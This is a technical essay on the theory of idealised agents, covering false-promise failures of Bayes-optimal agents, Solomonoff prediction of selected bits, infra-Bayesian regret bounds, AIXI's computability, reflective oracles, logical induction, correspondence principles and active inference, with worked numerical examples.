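A Bayes-optimal agent can fail if it thinks its actions might affect what it observes. In the post's next example, playing Y gives a loss of 1, playing X gives no loss, and each observation of 1 adds a loss of 10. The agent's actions don't affect the observations, but the observations repeatedly spell out a Morse code message promising 1,000 observations of 0 if the agent plays Y until step 1,000. The promise is false, and a new message then makes a similar promise about step 10,000, and so on.

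Whether the agent complies depends on its prior. Suppose that for every n it has a hypothesis under which the promise about step 10ⁿ is true, and that such messages are very unlikely under all its other hypotheses. After seeing a new message a few times, it may give the promise a probability of at least 1/2. As a rough estimate, the post compares a cost of 1 at step t with a saving of 10 at step 10t. The agent plays Y if

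1/2 × 10 × γ^(9t) > 1, which means t < ln 5/(9 ln(1/γ)) ≈ 0.18/(1 − γ).

The agent therefore complies for about 180 steps at γ = 0.999 and 1,800 steps at γ = 0.9999. In both cases these steps account for about 16% of the discounted weight, so the agent's normalised loss stays near 0.16 as γ goes to 1.

None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, because the effects of any single promise become negligible as γ goes to 1. The class can therefore be learnable, but it excludes environments that keep making false promises. The loss goes to 0 as γ goes to 1 if the number of false promises is fixed, but it does not shrink if they never end, because a more patient agent keeps acting on promises about more distant rewards.

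### Predicting the regular part of a sequence

This failure requires an unusual prior. A prior based on program length, like AIXI's, might do better, and researchers have studied whether it does for agents that only predict. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. If no program can generate the odd bits, the whole sequence lies outside the class of computable hypotheses, even though the rule for the even bits is easy to notice.

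Their predictor is Solomonoff induction, which weights programs in this way. M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. The plain version of the predictor gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/M(x). Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The normalised version divides M(xb) by M(x0) + M(x1) instead. If M(x) is 0.01, M(x0) is 0.004 and M(x1) is 0.0001, the plain version gives 0 a probability of 0.40 and the normalised version gives it 0.976.

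If a computable rule predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and is never wrong, the probability that the normalised version gives those bits tends to 1, whatever the other bits are. The plain version can fail even on the repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues choose the odd bits so that most of the remaining weight repeatedly belongs to programs that print nothing more. The probability of the correct even bit then stays above some positive number but does not converge to 1.

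Their proof for the normalised version relies on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of that result, but they prove a bound that also implies convergence. The squared errors on the bits that a rule determines have a finite sum, where the error at a bit is the probability given to the wrong value. The sum of the errors themselves may still be infinite, as it is for errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, whose squares add up to about 1.64. For a fully computable sequence, however, the sum of the errors is at most about 0.69 times the length in bits of its shortest program.

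Bauwens and Kuznetsov's bound on the squared errors grows exponentially with the length of the program that checks the rule. They don't know whether exponential growth is necessary. For classification, where the predictor must predict the label of an input of any kind, their bound grows only polynomially if the classifier runs within a fixed time limit.

Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens if the rule is random, for example if each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers this for a different predictor, one that belongs to its own hypothesis class. The hypotheses are programs that can consult a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of such programs, and it answers at random where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction.

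The proof uses a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts but moves any that break the rule to the nearest value the rule allows. This hypothesis is also in the class, so it has positive weight, and the predictor cannot do much worse than it. The same argument works for rules that only restrict a probability to an interval. If the rule's description length plus a constant is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. The question about random rules remains open for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor.

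These theorems concern predictors whose forecasts do not affect the sequence. The post's author is unsure whether an agent that chose actions using a Solomonoff prior would learn to ignore the false promises.

### Sets of environments as hypotheses

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others developed, the agent's hypotheses are partial rules. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the underlying idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a bet that pays $100 on red more if the ball comes from the first urn, and the same is true of a bet on black. No single probability of red can explain this, because the two bets on the second urn would then be worth $100 in total, just like the two bets on the first. But suppose a person considers every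 probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6 possible for the second urn and values each bet by its worst case. Each bet on the second urn is then worth $40, while each bet on the first is worth $50.

Infra-Bayesianism applies this to an agent in four steps:

1. A hypothesis is a set Θ of environments, which the post calls a law. For example, one law might contain every environment in which action X leads to an observation of 1 with a probability between 17% and 31%.
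2. The value of a policy under a law is its value in the worst environment in the set. One can picture an adversary, nicknamed Murphy, who knows the policy and picks that environment.
3. Regret compares this value with the best that any policy could guarantee:

Reg(π, Θ, γ) = max over π′ of min over ν in Θ of V(π′, ν) − min over ν in Θ of V(π, ν).

4. Learning a class of laws again means that regret goes to 0 under every law as γ goes to 1.

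The true environment only has to belong to one of the sets in the class, without being a hypothesis itself. The agent then earns at least the best guaranteed value for that set, minus its regret. If the environment belongs to several sets, this bound holds for the one with the highest guaranteed value.

The guaranteed value may be much lower than the value achievable in the true environment. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a bandit in which the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process sets these probabilities anew at every step. An infra-Bayesian agent with this single law always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. If the probabilities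 are always 0.7 and 0.4, the agent gets on average 0.3 less per step than it would from the first arm, yet its regret under the law is 0.

### Sets with one member

If every set contains a single environment, the minimum over a set is just the value in that environment. The regret of π under Θ = {ν} is then the best attainable value in ν minus the value of π in ν, which is the classical definition. A class that is learnable in the classical sense is therefore also learnable in the new one. Traps remain a problem too, since each of the two worlds in the heaven-or-hell example is also a law with one member.

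The updating rule also reduces to Bayes' rule when the set has only one member. After an observation, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps, for each member of the set, the expected reward from the histories that the observation has ruled out. It needs this number because the member that is worst over all histories may not be the worst over the remaining ones. With one member, there is nothing to compare, so the agent doesn't need the number. Aryal and colleagues checked the one-member case in four two-armed bandits, where their infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian one behaved identically.

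The reduction is exact for every γ, but a set that shrinks towards one member may not give the classical value. If a law allows the state in the earlier breakdown example to fail with any probability from 0 to ε, the worst-case value again depends on whether ε or γ reaches its limit first.

### What laws rule out

Laws do not automatically remove the failures described above. In the earlier case, Y costs 1 and each observation of 1 costs 10. If each law only limits the probability of a 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, then a policy that plays Y while the observations alternate still has low regret under every law. If a law keeps the probability of a 1 below 99%, the alternation is unlikely to last. If it allows a higher probability, an adversary can do more harm by showing a 1 almost every time, which costs at least 9.9 per step, than by alternating, which costs an average of 6 per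 step including the cost of playing Y.

Richer laws help with the square-free sequence, about 60.8% of which consists of 1s. The post considers a law under which every observation at a step divisible by 4 or 9 is 0 and the others are unrestricted. At worst, two thirds of the observations are then 1s, and the loss is 6.67 per step. An agent that always played Y on the square-free sequence would incur a loss of 6.08 + 1, or 7.08, per step, so it would have positive regret under this law. A finite-state law can therefore rule out a policy's failure on a sequence that no finite-state process generates.

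But the law rules out only part of the failure. The agent could play Y on up to 59% of the steps without losing more than 6.67. Laws that cover more squares rule out more of the failure.

| Squares covered by the law | Largest share of 1s | Share of steps on which the law still allows Y | Steps before the law repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.0% | 100% | 4 |
| 4, 9 | 66.7% | 59% | 36 |
| 4, 9, 25 | 64.0% | 32% | 900 |
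| 4, 9, 25, 49 | 62.7% | 19% | 44,100 |
| Squares of the first seven primes | 61.6% | 8% | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

The share approaches 0 as the laws grow, but it stays above 0 for every finite law in this series. According to the post, it is still unclear which laws an agent would need in practice and whether a realistic agent could hold them all.

The false promises can still deceive an infra-Bayesian agent with an unusual prior. If the only laws that allow for the messages also require the promises to be true, the agent has no other good explanation for the messages. An adversary free to choose the observations would have shown more 1s instead of spelling out messages.

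### Regret bounds and a first implementation

The post reports that every class of bandit laws is learnable, and that Kosoy proved the same for finite-state laws under which the agent can reach any state from any other, whatever the adversary does. More recent work also shows how quickly regret grows. In an example from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed expected number of leisure trips, but how they split them between the beach and the cinema depends unpredictably on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A law can fix the expected total and leave the split open. The total regret of Kosoy's algorithm over N days then grows like √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many days reduces regret per day about tenfold.

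*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this approach to tasks that consist of repeated episodes. Its prediction method resembles a betting market in which each law has a bettor who bets against the current forecasts. The forecasts cannot keep violating a true law, because that law's bettor would eventually win more money than the market contains. Another bettor profits if the forecasts are too optimistic about reward.

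Appel and Kosoy bound the regret over T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, by about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. The previous bound grew like T^(2/3). With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the new formula gives a regret per episode of 0.45 after a million episodes and 0.045 after 100 million, where the best guaranteed reward per episode is at most 1. Appel and Kosoy do not have an efficient algorithm that achieves this bound. In their setting, each episode starts afresh, so mistakes do not carry over.

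Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for problems without lasting states. In one test, the better of two arms was dangerous in some simulated worlds, where it could cause a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not estimate the probability of danger and prepared for the worst case. When 99% of the worlds were dangerous, its median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent that knew this percentage. A Bayesian agent that put the chance of danger at 1% had a median regret of 610. When only 1% of the worlds were dangerous, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew this percentage.

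### The hot stove

The post calls the general guarantees proved so far for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. In its example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand but knows no laws about anything else, so its guarantee assumes the worst about everything else. If the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, it is already doing better than the guarantee requires, so it could touch the stove and still meet the guarantee.

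The author doubts that adding laws to limit the average loss from all other events can solve the problem. A law about every 100 steps fails if good and bad periods keep getting longer. A law about the agent's whole discounted life would have to include γ, which can make a class unlearnable. Suppose a stove burns the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. Testing this takes up about 39% of the discounted weight, however patient the agent is. If the number of burns were fixed at 10,000, that share would go to 0 as γ goes to 1.

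A defender of the theory replied in the comments that an agent might touch the stove to explore, which any learner has to do. Early chemists may have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. The defender also expects that a prior can be both rich and practical to compute with, since simple deep learning algorithms already work well in many domains.

The author answered that this agent has already explored the stove and been burned many times, so it is odd that good weather removes the guarantee. The defender conceded that low regret does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile. The defender proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that is optimal for the true law even with a little added noise. But an environment can obey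 two laws at once, and there may be no policy that is optimal for both. The defender tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

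## Unlimited computing power for the agent or for its environment

Whether an agent can predict another agent in its environment may depend on how much computing power each has. Suppose two programs play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match, while its opponent wins 1 if they differ. Both programs are deterministic and can read each other's code. The agent can use up to B computing steps per move and the opponent up to b, and simulating a program takes twice as many steps as running it. The agent always wins if B is at least 2b, because it can work out the opponent's move, and always loses if b is at least 2B.

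The agent's reward per round tends to 1 if its budget B goes to infinity first, and to 0 if the environment's budget b does. If the budgets stay equal as they grow, neither program can simulate the other. No pair of fixed moves is stable, because one player would always gain by switching. In the only stable outcome, both players toss fair coins and each wins half the time.

Deterministic programs cannot choose at random, but a player with a source of random bits can secure 1/2 against an opponent with any budget. The limit is then 1/2 in both orders. The game leaves out much, such as shortcuts that predict a program without running it, but the same three cases appear in the theory of universal agents.

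### AIXI cannot meet its equal

AIXI corresponds to sending B to infinity first. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that AIXI is not computable, although every environment in its class is. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. An environment could then simulate AIXI, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. This environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some prior weight w.

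AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects would fall towards 0. But this environment would have predicted every reward correctly, so its weight would still be at least w, and deviating from the policy would therefore be worth at least w. With w = 0.001, AIXI would have to deviate once its expected value fell below 0.001. That contradicts the assumption that the environment gives AIXI a reward of 0 for following its own policy.

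No environment in AIXI's class can defeat it in this way, because none can compute its actions. For the same reason, the class does not include a world that contains a second AIXI, or even AIXI's own behaviour. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies "joint AIXI", which uses one universal prior to predict both its actions and its observations. The paper treats the actions as if an adversary chose them, since no hypothesis generates them.

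The earlier result then applies to sequences in which actions are the odd bits, observations are the even bits, and each observation repeats the action before it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never fully learns that the environment just repeats its last action. If its predictions are normalised, it learns every deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that keep it from fully learning.

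### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent can start with a larger class of hypotheses that includes the other agents, instead of learning partial rules as infra-Bayesian agents do. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why this would help. Suppose each player in a repeated game gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and plays a best response to its beliefs. Their play then approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone.

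The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some step t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about the other's t, a best response is to defect just before the other is likely to, which is also a strategy in this class. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains every best response.

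The class of all computable strategies fails because a best response to beliefs over its members may not be computable. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive weight.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, provide a class between these extremes. Its programs can toss coins and ask an oracle whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability above p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

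Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

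The oracle also handles programs that simulate each other forever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle answers as if its probability of outputting 1 were some number between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent can find that number to within 0.001 without running the program, by asking the oracle ten questions that each halve the remaining range.

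To choose between actions x and y with best attainable values V(x) and V(y), the agent takes a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V(x) − V(y))/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The oracle answers yes if x is better and no if y is better. If the values are equal, it may answer at random, but both actions are then optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore needs only the oracle that its hypotheses already use, so it belongs to its own hypothesis class. In the two-budget game, this corresponds to letting B and b grow together.

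A reflective oracle is itself a limit of computations. An algorithm can build one in stages. At stage k it assigns answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, and runs each program in those questions for at most k steps to check that the answers are consistent. If it cannot extend its answers to the next stage, it changes earlier ones. Each answer eventually stops changing, but the algorithm can't determine when that has happened.

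### What the players learn

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* concentrates on players who do not know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which players know a repeated game but not each other's strategies. It constructs a prior that covers every strategy computable with the oracle, and proves that Bayesian players with this prior approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with γ close to 0, these players end up choosing each side about half the time.

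If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they learn to play near-best responses. Suppose one player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern, but with the dogmatic priors described earlier, both expect a very bad outcome if they deviate. If all players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response tends to 1, even if the players start out unaware of one another.

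The randomness in these equilibria depends on exact ties. In matching pennies, a Bayes-optimal player randomises only if heads and tails have the same expected value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that small random changes to the payoffs, drawn from a continuous range, almost surely prevent such ties, and the players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class excludes changes by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle can influence the players' predictions enough to make the two values exactly equal.

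In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and all agents must use the same one, so someone must in effect have coordinated their designs. The objection is serious because an agent with a different oracle may follow a strategy outside the class. According to Wyeth and colleagues, every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, but only countably many are computable with any one oracle. They concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify, and consider it most reasonable for an agent that predicts itself and, more speculatively, for members of a common culture or parts of one mind.

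### Agents that count themselves as part of the world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent's own policy. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

This changes the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own defects, because it gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other does. If the agent instead thinks the other will match its choice with probability q, it expects 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q) from defecting. It cooperates if q is above 3/4.

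Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents. A universal prior makes agents more likely to believe in such correlations, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents. These agents may cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while Wyeth and colleagues' players approach a Nash equilibrium, which requires defection. Giving all agents the same unlimited computing power therefore does not determine how they will behave.

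### How many limits AIXI needs

A function is limit-computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value. The program does not have to show how close its current guess is. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be limit-computable, because ordinary computers cannot approximate anything harder.

Harder functions require nested limits. The arithmetical hierarchy is the standard scale of uncomputability, and Joseph Shoenfield showed that its levels correspond to the number of limits. Functions at level Δ₂ need one limit of a computable function, those at Δ₃ may need two nested limits, and those at Δ₄ may need three. The table translates Leike and Hutter's upper bounds into these terms.

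| Agent | Limits for an optimal policy | Limits for a policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, discounting, original definition of value | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, discounting, revised definition of value | 2 | 1 |

For some programming languages and some ε, the numbers for near-optimal AIXI cannot be lower. The finite-lifetime row concerns a single method that works for every lifetime m. For any one m there are only finitely many policies, so some program stores the best one as a table, but no single program can find the right table for every m.

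An optimal policy needs one more limit than a near-optimal one because of ties. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, the action with the higher estimate may keep changing, and a finite calculation may never settle whether the values are equal. An agent that accepts a loss of 0.01 can choose either action once it has estimated both values to within 0.005. The accepted loss can also shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate without requiring another limit, so a near-optimal agent loses very little in the long run.

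AIXI's original definition of value counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. With discounting, this definition needs an extra limit because some of the programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop, and nobody can identify all of them in advance. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The first action has zero value under this definition, so the agent takes the second.

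Calculating this value requires letting computing time go to infinity for each horizon m, and only then letting m grow. A longer horizon can lower the estimate because more programs may have stopped by then, and the definition discards their earlier rewards. Leike and Hutter's revised definition keeps those rewards. Since rewards are never negative, the estimated sum then never falls as the horizon or the computing time grows. The two limits therefore commute, so a program can replace them with a single limit in which both increase together.

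A reflective oracle also removes the extra limit needed to handle ties, because it breaks them at random. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI with a limit-computable reflective oracle therefore has a randomised algorithm that can return a provisional answer at any time, without a tolerance ε.

### A version of AIXI with a time limit

Hutter's AIXItl replaces these limits with finite budgets. It considers programs of at most l bits and lets each run for at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and claims an expected reward for it. AIXItl works as follows:

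1. Before it starts, it searches all proofs up to some length for proofs that a program never claims more than its policy's expected reward under AIXI's prior.
2. At every step, it runs all the programs that have such a proof.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

The proofs prevent a program from gaining control just by outputting a huge reward estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl's justified reward estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the budgets that has a short enough proof.

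The computing time per action is about 2ˡ × t. If l is 100 bits and each program runs for one second, a single action takes about 4 × 10²² years on one processor. The initial search for proofs also takes time exponential in the length of the proofs.

AIXItl is deterministic, so an opponent that can run well over 2ˡ × t steps could simulate it and beat it at matching pennies. A fixed opponent cannot do this once l and t are large enough, but for any fixed l and t, some more powerful opponent could.

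### Logical induction

An agent with limited computing power can also be uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows, such as the output of a long calculation. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a theory of this uncertainty. On each day n, an algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, while a slow theorem prover establishes which are true. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true.

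The algorithm is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor's prices converge to a consistent probability distribution. If a fast program can write down a sequence of provable statements, one per day, the price of the nth statement on day n tends to 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying the underpriced statements.

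Logical inductors also handle statements about their own prices. One such statement is "on day n, the price of this statement is below 50%". Its price on day n tends to 50% as n grows. As with the reflective oracle, the paradox disappears because the answer does not have to be a definite yes or no.

All these guarantees concern the limit. If we replace the prices of the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the result is still a logical inductor, so the criterion implies nothing about the prices on any particular day. The order of limits explains this, because Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm considers only the first n traders on day n. It eventually prevents any given trader from making unlimited profits, but on any given day it has not yet considered infinitely many traders, which may exploit patterns that the prices do not reflect. The algorithm is computable but far too slow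 for practical use.

### What more computing power buys

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. They measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under AIXI's prior, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. They conclude that universal intelligence can in principle keep improving as computing power grows, because some algorithms that approximate AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power.

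Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force versions of these algorithms would need very rapidly growing computing power to improve linearly. In AIXItl, for example, each extra bit of program length doubles the computing time. They estimate that effective computing power for AI, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AIXItl could consider programs only 3.3 bits longer each year. They note that more sophisticated approximations exist, and that breakthroughs in AI have come from making search more efficient, for example with better heuristics.

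Their measure also keeps the environments fixed while the agent's computing power grows, which corresponds to sending B to infinity first. In competitive settings, the environment's computing power grows too. Genewein and colleagues give the example of cyber-defence, where cheaper AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use much more of it. A defender's chances depend on how its computing power compares with the attacker's, so its chances could stay the same even if both sides' computing power grew a thousandfold.

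## Which limit a new theory of agency should have to reproduce

In matching pennies, an agent's reward per round tends to 1, 0 or 1/2 as its computing budget grows, depending on how its opponent's budget grows. The demand that a theory "recover the theory of unlimited agents in the limit" can therefore mean several things. Some researchers still treat it as a basic test, arguing that a complete theory of agents with a bound b on their resources should become the theory of unbounded agents as b goes to infinity, and is probably wrong if it does not. Sceptics reply that this restricts what a clean theory of bounded agents could look like but does not show that one exists. Bounded agents may need several theories, much as living things share some principles but use many different mechanisms. Defenders of the test expect a clean theory because, in their experience, flaws in an old theory usually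 point to a better one, and they never meant the test as a proof.

### Correspondence in physics

Physicists now mostly use the term "correspondence principle" for the requirement that quantum theory give the classical results for large orbits and energies, or as Planck's constant h goes to 0. Niels Bohr coined the term in 1920 for a narrower idea. An electron in an atom emits light when it jumps between energy levels, and Bohr linked each possible jump to a component of the electron's motion in the classical picture.

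In 1971 the philosopher Heinz Post generalised the principle to all theories, arguing that an acceptable new theory should explain the well-confirmed part of its predecessor. *To What Physics Corresponds* reports that Post also thought new theories take over "patterns" and "internal connections" from old ones. The paper discusses only physics and expresses doubt that similar considerations apply to any other empirical science.

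Agency is an even harder case because its classical results are theorems. Experiments showed that Newton's theory is accurate at low speeds and in weak gravity, but no experiment could show where Bellman's equation is accurate, because it holds for every problem that meets its assumptions.

In *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*, John Wentworth proved a version of this requirement for predictive models. Each model in this framework is given the long-run averages of some features of the data and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. Suppose an old model includes the fact that 80% of buses are late. A new model predicts better overall, but its features have no bearing on lateness, so it gives each bus a 50% chance of being late. Adding the old fact to the new model then reduces its average error by about 0.28 bits per bus.

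The proof compares the new model with a combined model that has the features of both the old and new models. Fitting a model means choosing a weight for each feature to minimise the average error. The combined model could give the old features zero weight, so it is never worse than the new model. If it is no better, and the best weights are unique, the old features must have zero weight. The combined model is then identical to the new one, so the new model already reproduced the old averages.

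Wentworth calls the result fairly trivial. It also assumes that both models know their averages exactly, so the amount of data goes to infinity before the comparison starts. And it concerns predictions, whereas Bellman's equation is used to choose actions. In the comments, Wentworth suggests that if a new model leads to a different action, the reason should lie somewhere the old model predicted badly. When the decision process is known, the old model has no bad predictions, so a new theory can lead to different actions from Bellman's equation only if it gives the agent a different goal. A comment on *Egan's Theorem* adds the quantitative requirement that a new theory's correction terms should be small wherever the old equation was already accurate.

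### When the limit is singular

The physicist Michael Berry illustrates singular limits with a maggot in an apple. The smaller the piece of maggot you find after a bite, the more you have eaten, so the experience gets worse as the piece shrinks towards nothing. But finding no maggot is fine. Hutter's agent that postpones its reward has the same structure, because it always gets more reward by waiting longer but gets none if it waits forever.

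Berry has also stressed that in physics the classical limit and the long-time limit need not commute. In a chaotic classical system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different motions, while the overlap between two quantum states never changes. Quantum predictions approach the chaotic ones if h goes to 0 at a fixed time, but a confined quantum system eventually stops behaving chaotically if time goes to infinity with h fixed.

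Philosophers disagree about what such cases imply. Robert Batterman argues that when a limit is singular, the old theory is not simply a special case of the new one. For example, he holds that although light is a wave, explaining the pattern common to all rainbows still requires the idea of surfaces on which light rays bunch together, which comes from the older ray theory.

Jeremy Butterfield replies that the surprising behaviour usually appears, in a weaker form, before the limit. One of his examples is a series of graphs that rise from −1 to 1 in a straight line between −1/N and 1/N. Each graph is continuous, but as N grows they approach a discontinuous step. Continuity is lost only at infinity, but the graph for N = 100 already looks very like a step. Similarly, the answer to "does the agent ever collect its reward?" changes from yes to no only at infinity, but the problem can already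 be seen in how long an agent that lives for 1,000 steps waits.

Norton distinguishes approximations from idealizations and compares three growing shapes by their ratio of surface area to volume. Each shape has a counterpart among the agents in earlier sections.

| Shape | Limit of the ratio | Limit shape and its ratio | Counterpart as γ goes to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder of radius 1 with round ends, growing longer | 2 | Infinite cylinder, 2 | The commuter, whose best policy stops changing |
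| Ellipsoid of radius 1, growing longer | 3π/4, about 2.36 | Infinite cylinder, 2 | The postponing agent, whose policies converge to waiting forever |
| Sphere, growing in every direction | 0 | None | The robust decision process whose best action keeps switching |

In all three cases, the limit of the ratio is a good approximation for large shapes, but only the cylinder has a limit shape whose ratio equals that limit. A correspondence requirement should therefore be that a new theory's values approach the classical values. The requirement can also include reproducing the classical limit agent, but only if that agent exists and attains the limit of the values.

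### Active inference as a test case

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed. Instead of a reward function, the agent has a probability distribution C over states, with more probability on the states it prefers, and it picks actions that bring the states it predicts close to C. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when such an agent also maximises reward. They assume finitely many states and actions, a lifetime of T steps without discounting, and an agent that knows the transition probabilities and the reward R(s) of every state. They then set

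C(s) proportional to exp(βR(s)),

where β measures how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. It prefers a state with reward 1 to a state with reward 0 by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, and by 22,000 to 1 at β = 10.

The agent minimises its expected free energy G, which in this setting is the relative entropy between the predicted states and C. Apart from a constant, this is the same as maximising

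β × expected total reward + entropy of the predicted states.

The entropy is higher when the future is more uncertain. As β goes to infinity, reward outweighs entropy, which then only breaks ties between plans with equal expected reward.

Whether the agent's actions become Bellman-optimal also depends on how it plans. In the standard version, the agent gives every fixed sequence of actions a weight of exp(−G), adds up the weights of all sequences that start with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β goes to infinity, this method is optimal for T = 1. It can be suboptimal for longer lifetimes because a fixed sequence does not change in response to what happens along the way.

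Suppose a commuter can walk to work by the main road, for a reward of 0.75, or through a park with two gates, one of which is locked each day at random. In the park, the commuter gets a reward of 1 for turning left from the north gate or right from the south gate, and 0 for a wrong turn. A commuter who looks at the gates before turning always gets 1. But "park, then left" and "park, then right" each earn only 0.5 on average, so for large β the standard agent takes the main road. For β below 2.77 it takes the park, but only because the random gate adds ln 2 to the entropy.

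In a newer version, called sophisticated inference, the agent plans backwards from the last step. At each earlier step, it assumes that it will later choose the best action for whatever state it is in. In the example, it takes the park for every β. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β goes to infinity, this version is Bellman-optimal for any finite T. Both results extend to agents that observe their state only partially, if they infer it correctly.

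The theorems concern the limit of the agent's choices as β grows, not the choices of an agent with infinite β. At β = ∞, C assigns zero probability to every state that lacks the highest reward, so any plan that might pass through such a state has infinite expected free energy. Both of the commuter's routes pass through such states, because neither the park nor the main road gives a reward on the way, so an agent with infinite β would be indifferent between them. In Norton's terms, β → ∞ gives a good approximation but a bad idealization.

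For finite β, the recursive agent's total reward over T steps falls short of the Bellman optimum by at most T ln S/β, where S is the number of states, because the entropy adds at most ln S per step. For 4 states, 10 steps and β = 1,000, this bound is about 0.014.

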